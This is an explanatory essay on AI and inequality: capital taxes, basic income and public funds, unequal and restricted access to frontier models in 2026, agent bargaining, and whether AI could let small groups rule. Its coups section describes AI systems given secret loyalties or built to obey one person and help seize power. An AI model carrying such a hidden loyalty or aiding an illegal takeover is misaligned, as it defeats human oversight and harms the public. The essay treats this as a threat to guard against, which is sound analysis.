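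Alexander thinks governments will quite likely intervene. Voters who accept great fortunes because capitalism produces growth might be less tolerant of immortal plutocrats who don't work. He thinks taxes that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would eventually make everyone equal. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in one respect, because the state would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. These arguments assume that voters keep the power to tax.

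### Relative and absolute poverty

A permanent gap need not leave anyone destitute. If output per head rises tenfold and the state shares 5 per cent of it equally, everyone receives half of today's average income, whether or not they own anything, but only a twentieth of the new average. People living on that payment alone would have a modest living by today's standards but would be very poor compared with the owners. Things that stay scarce, such as land in popular places, could cost far more than they can afford.

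The result depends mostly on growth. If output per head only doubled, the same 5 per cent would come to a tenth of today's average income, which would leave people who have no wages destitute. A tenfold rise takes 116 years at 2 per cent growth a year, but about 14 years at the 18 per cent that output growth eventually reaches in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

The payment also has to keep up with the economy. If it starts at 5 per cent of output and rises by 2 per cent a year while output grows by 18 per cent, it will be worth less than 1 per cent of output after 14 years. Growiec and colleagues predict that capital owners would lobby for this kind of slow increase.

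### What redistribution has to change

Growiec and colleagues compare policies by their effect on the variance of relative income. To calculate it, divide each person's income by the average, so that the average person has 1, and then take the average squared distance from 1. If a person's capital income and wages are unrelated, and AI software earns nothing separately, the formula is short:

variance = (capital share)² × variance of capital income + (labour share)² × variance of wages

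Suppose the variance is 9 for capital income and 1 for wages. The total is 0.16 × 9 + 0.36 × 1, or 1.8, when capital earns 40 per cent of all income, and it rises to 9 when capital earns everything. In reality, well-paid people tend to own more capital, so the full formula includes extra terms that increase the total while wages still make up part of income.

If the state takes half of all capital income and shares it equally, a person who had four times the average ends up with 2.5 times, and a person who had nothing gets half the average. Everyone's distance from the average halves, so the variance falls by three quarters, from 9 to 2.25. A tax of about 55 per cent would bring it back to 1.8.

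The tax that funds a basic income matters as much as the payment. Growiec and colleagues call a basic income neutral by itself because it adds the same amount to every income, leaving the absolute gaps between incomes unchanged. Relative to the higher average income, the gaps would be somewhat smaller. A basic income funded by taxing wages would run out of money as wages disappeared.

Universal basic capital gives people a right to part of the income from capital, for example through equal shares in a public fund. If such a fund held half of all capital, the variance would also be 2.25, but ownership would be less concentrated, and the payments would grow with the capital stock without a vote to increase them. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, because a few buyers could otherwise acquire them all.

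| Policy, with revenue shared equally | Ownership of capital | Income inequality after full automation | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower | Fails if people can sell their shares |
| Tax on capital, computing hardware or robots | Unchanged | Lower | Owners can move or hide capital |
| Permits to build computing hardware and robots | Unchanged | Lower | Needs close monitoring |
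| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | Resources earn a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | Misses output that AI uses for itself |
| Tax on the use of AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged | Software's share of income falls towards zero |

The poor result for the software tax may be surprising, since a few companies own the best AI. Growiec and colleagues think the tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run. That advantage fades as income shifts from software to the scarcer chips and robots.

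The framework deliberately leaves out people's preferences and market structure, so it shows which incomes a policy must reach but not how owners would respond to that policy.

### Could owners escape a capital tax?

People care much more about where they live than about where their money is. An investor can avoid a tax by putting all new investment in another country, without moving existing factories. Trammell and Patel calculate that an investor who starts with equal holdings in two countries and earns 5 per cent a year needs about a decade to hold twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the other. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes no more than a year. Robots that need no local workers could also operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters.

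Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax high enough to contain inequality would need international agreement, and they are not hopeful that countries would reach one. Today, other countries can punish a small tax haven with little harm to themselves, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow all those countries combined.

Some proposals would make it harder for companies to avoid paying. Growiec and colleagues discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen and co-authors, in which states cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would have less to hide because they would pay before building anything. This plan also needs an international agreement. Garman's proposal bases each company's contribution to a public fund on its domestic sales, so moving factories abroad would not reduce its bill.

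Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax on capital would hurt workers as long as the economy still needs their labor. If savers want a certain return after tax, they will save less until the return before tax has risen enough to provide it. Firms then have fewer machines per worker, so wages fall. The capital stock shrinks more when machines can replace people more easily.

The earlier example with an elasticity of 2, in which savers wanted a 3 per cent return, supports this. With a 50 per cent tax on the return after depreciation, machines must earn 6 per cent before tax for savers to get their 3 per cent. In the long run, the capital stock is two thirds smaller than without the tax and wages are 21 per cent lower. Even if workers receive all the revenue, it makes up for only 12 of those 21 points, so they are about 9 per cent worse off.

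The damage takes time, however. If the state introduced the tax after the capital stock had reached its full size, workers would at first gain about 19 per cent. They would lose that gain only as owners stopped replacing old machines, though with AI chips this could happen within a few years.

The argument against capital taxes is weaker once machines can do everything, though Albrecht believes the taxes would still fail workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, extra machines no longer raise wages at that point, so having fewer of them does not lower wages. But the taxes do slow growth. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, owners reinvest 80 per cent of what they keep after tax, and people spend their public payments. A 50 per cent tax on these earnings at first pays everyone five times as much as a 10 per cent tax. But capital grows by 8 per cent a year instead of 14.4, and after 28 years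 the lower tax pays more.

A tax on consumption avoids much of this problem, because a constant rate does not penalise saving. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Korinek and Lockwood that gives such taxes the main role during the transition. The poor spend a larger share of their income than the rich, so the tax would need progressive rates or an accompanying equal payment to everyone. It would also leave most capital with its current owners. It may therefore be sensible to tax consumption while wages still depend on investment, and to use that time to spread ownership, before nearly all income goes to capital.

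### Could welfare itself create an underclass?

City Journal rejects the prediction of a permanent underclass, arguing that people's wants are infinite, so workers who lose one job can find another. The article warns instead that a welfare state funded by AI could recreate the underclass that Americans debated in the 1980s and 1990s, a group of people who could work but lived on benefits, often amid crime and drug abuse. It cites evidence that small trials of cash payments reduce work slightly and larger programmes reduce it more, whereas American welfare reform sent millions of single mothers to work.

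This argument assumes that people have decent jobs to give up. If machines do everything and wages are tiny, a basic income cannot trap people, because they have no better option. The argument is stronger during a long transition. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment, and in that economy large payments could tempt people out of work. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments generally find better well-being and limited effects on work. But no country has made a basic income permanent, and people may behave differently if they expect the money for life.

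Money also doesn't give people anything to do. Milanović expects AI to leave many people unemployable. He thinks it's naive to assume that payments would keep them content, and warns that ambitious politicians or owners could exploit their anger.

### Proposals in 2026

By June 2026 President Trump was saying that the public should get a cut of the AI boom (Hembree, 2026, *Who Gets the AI Money?*). In July the Financial Times reported a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give 5 per cent of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Citizens would share the returns. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the donation at between 1 and 5 per cent and reports that OpenAI had discussed the idea with White House officials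 for more than a year.

OpenAI also published a paper on industrial policy in April, and in August it announced grants to 14 independent projects to test and challenge such ideas in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. Its earlier structure promised to share more. According to Alexander, OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their stake and pledged the rest to a nonprofit, but later announced plans for a more ordinary for-profit company.

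Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, with a bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in major AI companies. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the resulting fund at $7 trillion and argues that AI companies are too unlike the industries that pay for Norway's and Alaska's funds.

$7 trillion shared among about 340 million Americans comes to roughly $20,600 each. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get about $820 annually. A 5 per cent stake in the same companies would pay $82. Neither payment would replace a wage at current valuations, and neither would help people in other countries. The payments could become large only if the companies grew enormously, but that is also when people would be most likely to need them.

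Public ownership also raises the question of control. Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, compares giving every citizen shares that they cannot resell with nationalising the companies and paying the profits into a fund. Both could distribute income in much the same way, but only nationalisation would let the state control what the companies do. A small donated stake might even work in the companies' favour, because a government that pays its citizens out of AI profits has a reason to protect those profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

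## Who will be able to use the most capable AI?

The public funds that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would give people income from AI, but they would not determine who gets to use it. A student can learn chemistry from a free chatbot without owning any shares, and a pensioner whose fund owns AI companies may never use AI at all. Having access to some AI is also different from having access to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time. The United States leads in developing frontier models but ranked 21st for the share of working-age people who use AI, according to Microsoft's ranking for the second quarter of 2026.

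### When a few months' delay matters

For many purposes, AI only has to be good enough. A child learning fractions needs a tutor that explains fractions correctly and patiently, and loses nothing if children elsewhere have a tutor that could also explain quantum field theory. The same is true of much routine medicine, such as checking whether two drugs interact badly. If a poor country gets such a model a year late, its people lose a year of benefits, and some may die as a result, but after that they have what they need.

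When people compete using AI, there may be no level of capability that is always good enough. Leicht's essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, in the magazine Asterisk, gives the examples of cyber attack and defence, financial trading and large-scale services. A bank's software has to withstand the AI that attackers have today, so last year's defences may be useless. In trading, the first firm to notice an underpriced share takes most of the profit.

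Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and one country always gets new models two months late. Its rivals will always have AI that can complete tasks about 40 per cent longer than its own AI can. The delay will hardly affect the country's schools, but its traders and security teams will be at a constant disadvantage, even though their AI is improving as fast as anyone's.

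Whether someone needs the most capable AI can depend on their goal as well as the activity. A good-enough AI tutor serves a pupil who wants to learn mathematics, but perhaps not one who is competing with thousands of others for a few hundred university places.

### The gap between countries

Microsoft regularly estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) with second-quarter figures from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026). The Global North means roughly the world's richer countries.

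| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has barely changed. In the second quarter, the number of users grew proportionally slightly faster in the South (about 5.2 per cent) than in the North (4.7 per cent). Differences between individual countries are much larger. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of 73.3 per cent for the United Arab Emirates and 13.4 per cent for Thailand.

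Microsoft bases these estimates on telemetry, the anonymised usage data that its software sends back. It then adjusts for the market shares of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Microsoft acknowledges the measure is imperfect. The adjustments probably matter most in poorer countries, where many people go online only by phone and Microsoft has less direct data. Someone who asked a chatbot one question also counts the same as a programmer who runs ten AI agents all day.

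Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 measured how much people in different countries use Claude, the company's own AI model. Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference. One company's customers are a poor sample of all AI users, but these figures suggest that counting users hides much of the inequality in how much people use AI.

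Price is only one barrier. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity supplies, poor internet connections and a lack of skills, and recommends cheap "small AI" for particular tasks in local languages. Language seems to matter. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that work better in Asian languages, and South Korea's rate rose from 37.1 to 40.6 per cent in one quarter.

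### Who gains from the same tool

If AI helps weaker workers most, wide access could narrow some gaps. There is good evidence that it does so in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved most, while the most experienced hardly gained.

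Results were less encouraging in Kenya, where Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small-business entrepreneurs, giving some an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. On average, the mentor made no detectable difference to revenue and profits. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained from it, but those who were struggling did worse with it, apparently because they asked for advice on harder problems.

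The two results are compatible. A support agent gets a suggested answer to a specific question, often one that skilled colleagues have already solved many times. An entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, so existing judgment matters more. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, doubt that the benefit to novices will last after a move to AI agents, which carry out whole processes with little human help. An agent that handles the entire conversation replaces the novice rather than making them more productive.

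### The restricted releases of 2026

Until 2026, paying customers in most countries could usually use the best models soon after their developers finished them. That changed on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company chose a restricted release, in which only selected customers, countries or agencies can use a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They could use the model to repair their own systems and would share up to $100 million in free use.

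According to Leicht, the first group included no firm or government outside the United States. Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Eight weeks after the launch, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will eventually need such tools for defence.

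On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

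The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against a method of bypassing its restrictions. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some American organisations could use Mythos 5 sooner, because the government approved their access on 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In the same week, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got the model first, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the public would get it on 9 July, about two weeks later.

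None of these delays lasted long enough to change the distribution of wealth or power between countries, so the events matter more as evidence of what a government can do. Companies around the world, including some in allied countries, had started using Fable 5 as an ordinary commercial product, and an order from one government cut them off in an evening. The order gave the United States no lasting advantage because it also cut off Americans, but a company that could check nationality could have kept serving American citizens while excluding everyone else.

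It is still unclear who decides who can use the newest models. According to Leicht, a June executive order gives the US government exclusive access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but Fortune (2026) reports that companies share them voluntarily. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported in July that the White House had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, though an official denied that it approves releases. By October the government had a framework for such decisions but had not published it. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Also in October, the White House withdrew a decision to stop British officials from testing advanced American models, according to press reports cited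 in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

### Countries on a permanent periphery

Leicht thinks the people who worry most about a permanent underclass, many of them in San Francisco, are among the best protected. If AI makes American companies enormously rich, American voters can tax them, regulate them or stop them. The 193 countries without a frontier developer have no such power, so whole countries could end up in a permanently weaker position.

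If AI keeps advancing quickly, American developers collect most of the gains, and the best AI comes to dominate the economy and military strategy, those developers and their government will have several reasons to limit foreign access to the best models. Rivals can train cheaper copies on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Foreign customers might misuse the model. And if there isn't enough computing power for everyone, serving Americans first is politically easiest.

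Countries without access would still be affected. A German manufacturer would have to compete with foreign firms that use better AI, and criminals could use AI against targets anywhere. Leicht expects people in these countries to live well by today's standards, with growing incomes and better health, but to fall ever further behind and have little influence over world affairs.

Countries may make this worse by trying to protect themselves. If a government requires its public offices to buy domestic AI and then extends the rule to private companies, those companies' costs will rise above their foreign competitors'. They will then need protection too, and the barriers will spread through the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later rejoined world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. Leicht doubts that ageing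 European economies could do the same, because the rest of the world would be advancing faster than they were.

He advises middle powers such as Germany and Japan to bargain for access instead. They could offer sites, electricity and money for American data centres in return for guaranteed use of the models that run there. They could also strengthen their control over products AI companies need, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines and South Korea with memory chips.

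The advice to avoid isolation is sensible, but paying for a service did not protect foreign customers from the order of 12 June, and Leicht does not resolve this difficulty. Leicht argues that the United States would hesitate to break a deal if this meant giving up data centres abroad. That is plausible in normal times but less so in a security crisis, when access would matter most. A country that depends entirely on American models therefore needs a fallback, even if it is somewhat weaker.

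A comfortable, self-governing country on the periphery is relatively poor but not a dystopia. It could become one if a stronger country used its advantage to dictate how people there live, or if they could no longer earn a living.

### The end of catch-up growth

The second of those dangers is greater for poor countries, because they need demand for their workers to catch up with rich ones. If a factory worker costs $20 an hour in a rich country and $3 in a poor one, a company can save money by moving the factory to the poor country. Workers there learn new skills, wages rise, and the country can move on to more valuable products. But if a robot can do the same work anywhere for $2 an hour, the company has no reason to move, and no worker can earn more than $2 an hour for it.

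*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. It adds that new technology may reduce the need for natural resources as well as labour, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting raw materials. *The Next Great Divergence* (United Nations Development Programme, 2025) warns that, in Asia and the Pacific, AI could end a long period in which poorer countries narrowed the gap with richer ones.

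Access to the best AI would only partly solve this problem. It could give a poor country excellent teaching, medical care and engineering at almost no cost, which might improve life there more than decades of ordinary growth. But it would not give people something to sell, and they would still need income to buy food, energy and machines from abroad. That income would depend on ownership or on transfers from richer countries. Countries now tax and redistribute mostly within their own borders, so a worker in Bangladesh who loses a job to a robot in Texas has no claim on the robot's profits.

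The effect also depends on how much work machines can do. As long as robots remain expensive or clumsy, AI could help poor countries catch up by spreading knowledge that only rich countries' experts now have.

### When AI agents bargain with one another

Unequal access can also affect people within the same country, especially if they use AI agents to deal with companies. Sharp and colleagues describe three kinds of inequality. Some people can't use an agent because they can't afford one or lack the skills. Others have a less capable agent, which may reason poorly, work slowly or not be connected to the databases and payment systems it needs. And some can run only one agent while an insurance company runs thousands.

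Some argue that AI agents differ from older technology in two ways. A person with many agents is more like an employer with a large staff than like someone with a better computer. Agents can also compete directly with each other, so how well one person's agent does depends partly on the quality of other people's agents.

If a buyer is willing to pay up to $10,000 for a used car and the dealer would accept $8,000, two equally good AI agents might settle at $9,000. If the dealer's agent is better and wins three quarters of the $2,000 between those limits, the price is $9,500. The buyer still pays less than the car is worth to them, so they may never realise that they lost $500 by having the weaker agent. If the same thing happened with rent, insurance and everything else a household buys, it would be like a sales tax of more than 5 per cent that companies kept.

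Early experiments suggest that this can happen. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. The results depended heavily on which model each side used, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. A later paper, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), cites four works as early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably. One of them, *Agentic Inequality*, is a conceptual framework that itself relies on Zhu and colleagues, so the evidence is thinner than four citations suggest. It also comes mainly from artificial settings. In real shops, most goods have fixed prices, competitors can undercut a dealer who overcharges, and consumers can walk away.

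Agents could also help people who are now at a disadvantage. Companies know far more about prices and contract terms than their customers. A free agent that compares offers, detects misleading prices and fills in benefit forms could help poor people more than rich people, who can already pay for advice. Several ordinary agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, particularly if they use different models, though adding more copies of the same agent soon stops helping much.

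Sharp and colleagues discuss a right to an agent of reasonable quality, which they call universal basic agency. This would work well for filling in forms, where an agent only has to be good enough. It would help less in a negotiation, because the other side can still buy a better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, which would suit negotiation better. Companies with better agents would have little reason to join unless the law required it.

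### Longer lives and enhanced abilities

If AI leads to treatments that greatly extend life, a delay in access could be fatal. HIV drugs are a partial precedent. They transformed treatment in rich countries from 1996 but initially cost more than $10,000 a year. Few Africans got them until cheaper generic versions arrived in the following decade, and millions died in the meantime. The price eventually fell, which gives some reason to expect that AI-designed medicines would also spread, at least if they are cheap to manufacture.

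Life extension could make wealth inequality more durable, even if it were limited to the rich for only a few decades, because owners who don't die don't divide their fortunes among heirs. Enhanced memory or intelligence would be partly a competitive advantage, so children whose parents could not afford it might fall behind even if their own abilities had not changed. These possibilities are far more speculative than unequal access to AI itself.

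### Why the gap could stay small

According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), AI has so far spread faster than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone did, reaching more than 1.2 billion people within three years. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Free chatbots have reached poor people much sooner than most new technologies did, and at a much lower price.

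Competition also makes it hard to reserve good models for the richest customers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for each use. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) says competition, mainly from GPT-5.6, made that plan untenable. Anthropic kept the model in its more expensive subscriptions, but customers on the cheaper Pro plan still had to buy credits to use it. Access was wider than the company had intended but still depended on income.

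Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer the strongest protection against exclusion, because no company or government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers both an open model and a free chatbot, and Microsoft reports that DeepSeek has become popular in Africa and in countries such as Cuba and Iran.

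A three-month lag hardly matters for tutoring or routine medical advice. Delay matters much more in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Even when a large model is free to download, running it requires expensive chips and skilled engineers. A hospital that cannot afford them would have to rent access from a provider that could cut it off.

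Leicht expects the lag to grow, because the leading companies can spend far more on computing power than those behind them, and some Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open releases. Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report cited by Semafor. If they did, copies already downloaded would keep working, but without new releases they would fall further behind.

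## Could a small group use AI to rule everyone else?

A government that can decide who uses the best AI has considerable power over companies and other countries. AI could also give rulers more power over their own citizens by doing the work that rulers now need those citizens to do.

Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to grow food, run industries, collect taxes and fight wars. People can refuse to do these things, so rulers have had to offer them something in return, sometimes including legal rights and the vote. If machines could do all this work, rulers would lose nothing when people refused. Any rights that people had only because rulers needed their work would then be insecure. Much of the disagreement is about how many of today's rights exist only for that reason.

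### Why elites gave up power

The argument builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries largely to prevent revolution. Higher wages or poor relief might not have calmed people for long, because the elites could have withdrawn them once the threat had passed. The vote was a more credible promise because it gave ordinary people lasting influence over taxes and spending. Industrialisation also made democracy less frightening to the rich, because factories are harder to divide among the poor than landed estates and factory owners benefit from educated workers.

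Suppose democracy would cost an elite 20 per cent of its income in taxes. Putting down a revolt would cost 5 per cent for police and soldiers, plus 25 per cent in production lost to strikes, so the elite would do better to concede the vote. If robots did the work, strikes would cost nothing and repression would cost only 5 per cent. Democracy would still cost at least 20 per cent, and probably more, since people without wages would want more redistribution. Trammell and Patel cite Ben Garfinkel's 2021 version of this argument, in which people lose their political power after AI has taken away their economic power.

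In *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), von Knebel reviews the research on why democracy spread and doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason. Countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who were fairly well armed, still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Gun ownership is a poor test, though, because people can also threaten a government by striking, which doesn't require guns. Von Knebel gives more weight to war. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around the time of a major war, when governments were asking citizens to fight and to pay higher taxes. Employers also came to want educated workers, although the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and no single factory owner gained much from them.

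This changes the account of the past more than the forecast, because AI could replace soldiers and educated workers as well as strikers. However, one of the causes that von Knebel discusses might favor democracy. According to the political scientist Carles Boix, the rich fear democracy less when they can move their capital abroad, because voters then cannot tax it heavily. Automated factories could be easier to move than today's, so the rich might resist democracy less, but only because voters would be less able to tax them.

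### An elite that needs nobody

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme case that he considers unlikely but worth preparing for. Even a feudal lord depended on peasants, a blacksmith and a steward, and lived among them. A rich family today might own a car factory and spend the profits on food, cooks and gardeners, paying taxes at nearly every step. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its household. It would then sell nothing and hire nobody, so the state would have no transactions to tax. Carvalho thinks such families would have no material interest in anyone else's health or education. They might also lose any sense of belonging to the same society.

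Complete self-sufficiency is implausible. Carvalho himself notes that one Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the world's advanced processors and that a single Dutch company builds the machines that print them. Wealthy families would still have to buy chips, which would leave the state something to tax. But Carvalho also mentions that an elite club might trade only among its own members, in which case their dependence on one another would give outsiders no leverage.

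Cheap, widely available AI would not solve the problem either. It would stop a few companies from coercing customers with threats to cut them off, and Carvalho accepts that this would make AI companies less powerful. But an employer who can run a capable AI on an ordinary computer needs workers as little as one who rents it from a monopolist.

### The comparison with oil

Rentier states are countries that get much of their income from sources other than their citizens' work, such as oil or minerals. Many of them are poor and autocratic despite these resources. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could have a similar effect everywhere. Governments now build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain much less from paying teachers, even if parents always preferred human ones.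 Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because AI does not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. This indicator has limits, since the difference in revenue explains little of the difference in how Norway and Saudi Arabia treat their citizens.

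Among autocracies, too, resource wealth has led to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea still had an infant mortality rate of 109 per thousand in 2010, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to win loyalty by providing public services. If they are right, rulers would have less reason to provide those services if AI made revolts easy to suppress.

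Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the discussion site LessWrong that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

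Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, often from before they had any oil, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hinder democracy around 1980, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries and started to collect most of the profits. If they are right, the danger depends on who controls the income as well as how large it is.

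The record of oil states suggests that a government's independence from its taxpayers is most dangerous where institutions are weak when the money arrives. That is somewhat reassuring for established democracies, but less than Norway's success implies. After the discovery of oil, Norwegians kept their jobs, went on paying taxes and could still strike. AI might both give a government new income and take away its citizens' ability to withhold their work. Established democracies can also decay. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study that found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline begins.

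### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also take power suddenly, while most people still have jobs. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, the need for many people to cooperate.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, ran into that obstacle on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and within a few hours 190 lawmakers entered the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon complied, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Robotic troops that obeyed only the president might have cleared the building before the vote.

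Davidson and co-authors describe three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. The head of a state or company could insist on AI systems that are loyal to one person rather than to the law. Somebody who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed while the government and the armed forces came to rely on it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyber attack. Restricted releases can make such exclusive access more likely, even when companies have good safety reasons for them.

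One proposed safeguard against these dangers is for developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Outside auditors could also check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions could share access to the most capable systems so that none has a decisive advantage.

The argument depends on armed forces and governments handing over much of their work to AI, and they have reasons to do so slowly. Soldiers still do most of the fighting, and officials still run most government offices. A group plotting a takeover would probably also face rivals and investigators with good AI. But these protections could weaken gradually as armed forces and governments buy more AI systems, without anyone deciding to give them up. The safeguards also have to be in place before a takeover, because a group that had already seized power would have no reason to introduce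 them.

### Evidence from repression in China

Rulers who keep power by force need to find and deter their opponents, and AI already helps with this. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with the facial-recognition contracts of local police and other security agencies. Local agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies) led to an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

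Finding out whether the technology worked is harder, because agencies bought more of it in places that already had more unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They predicted when protests were likely in each place from 18 weather measurements and unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police had more AI.

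An increase of one standard deviation in facial-recognition AI cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter, and the combination of AI and new surveillance cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. The lack of effect from those bodies' AI makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better local government.

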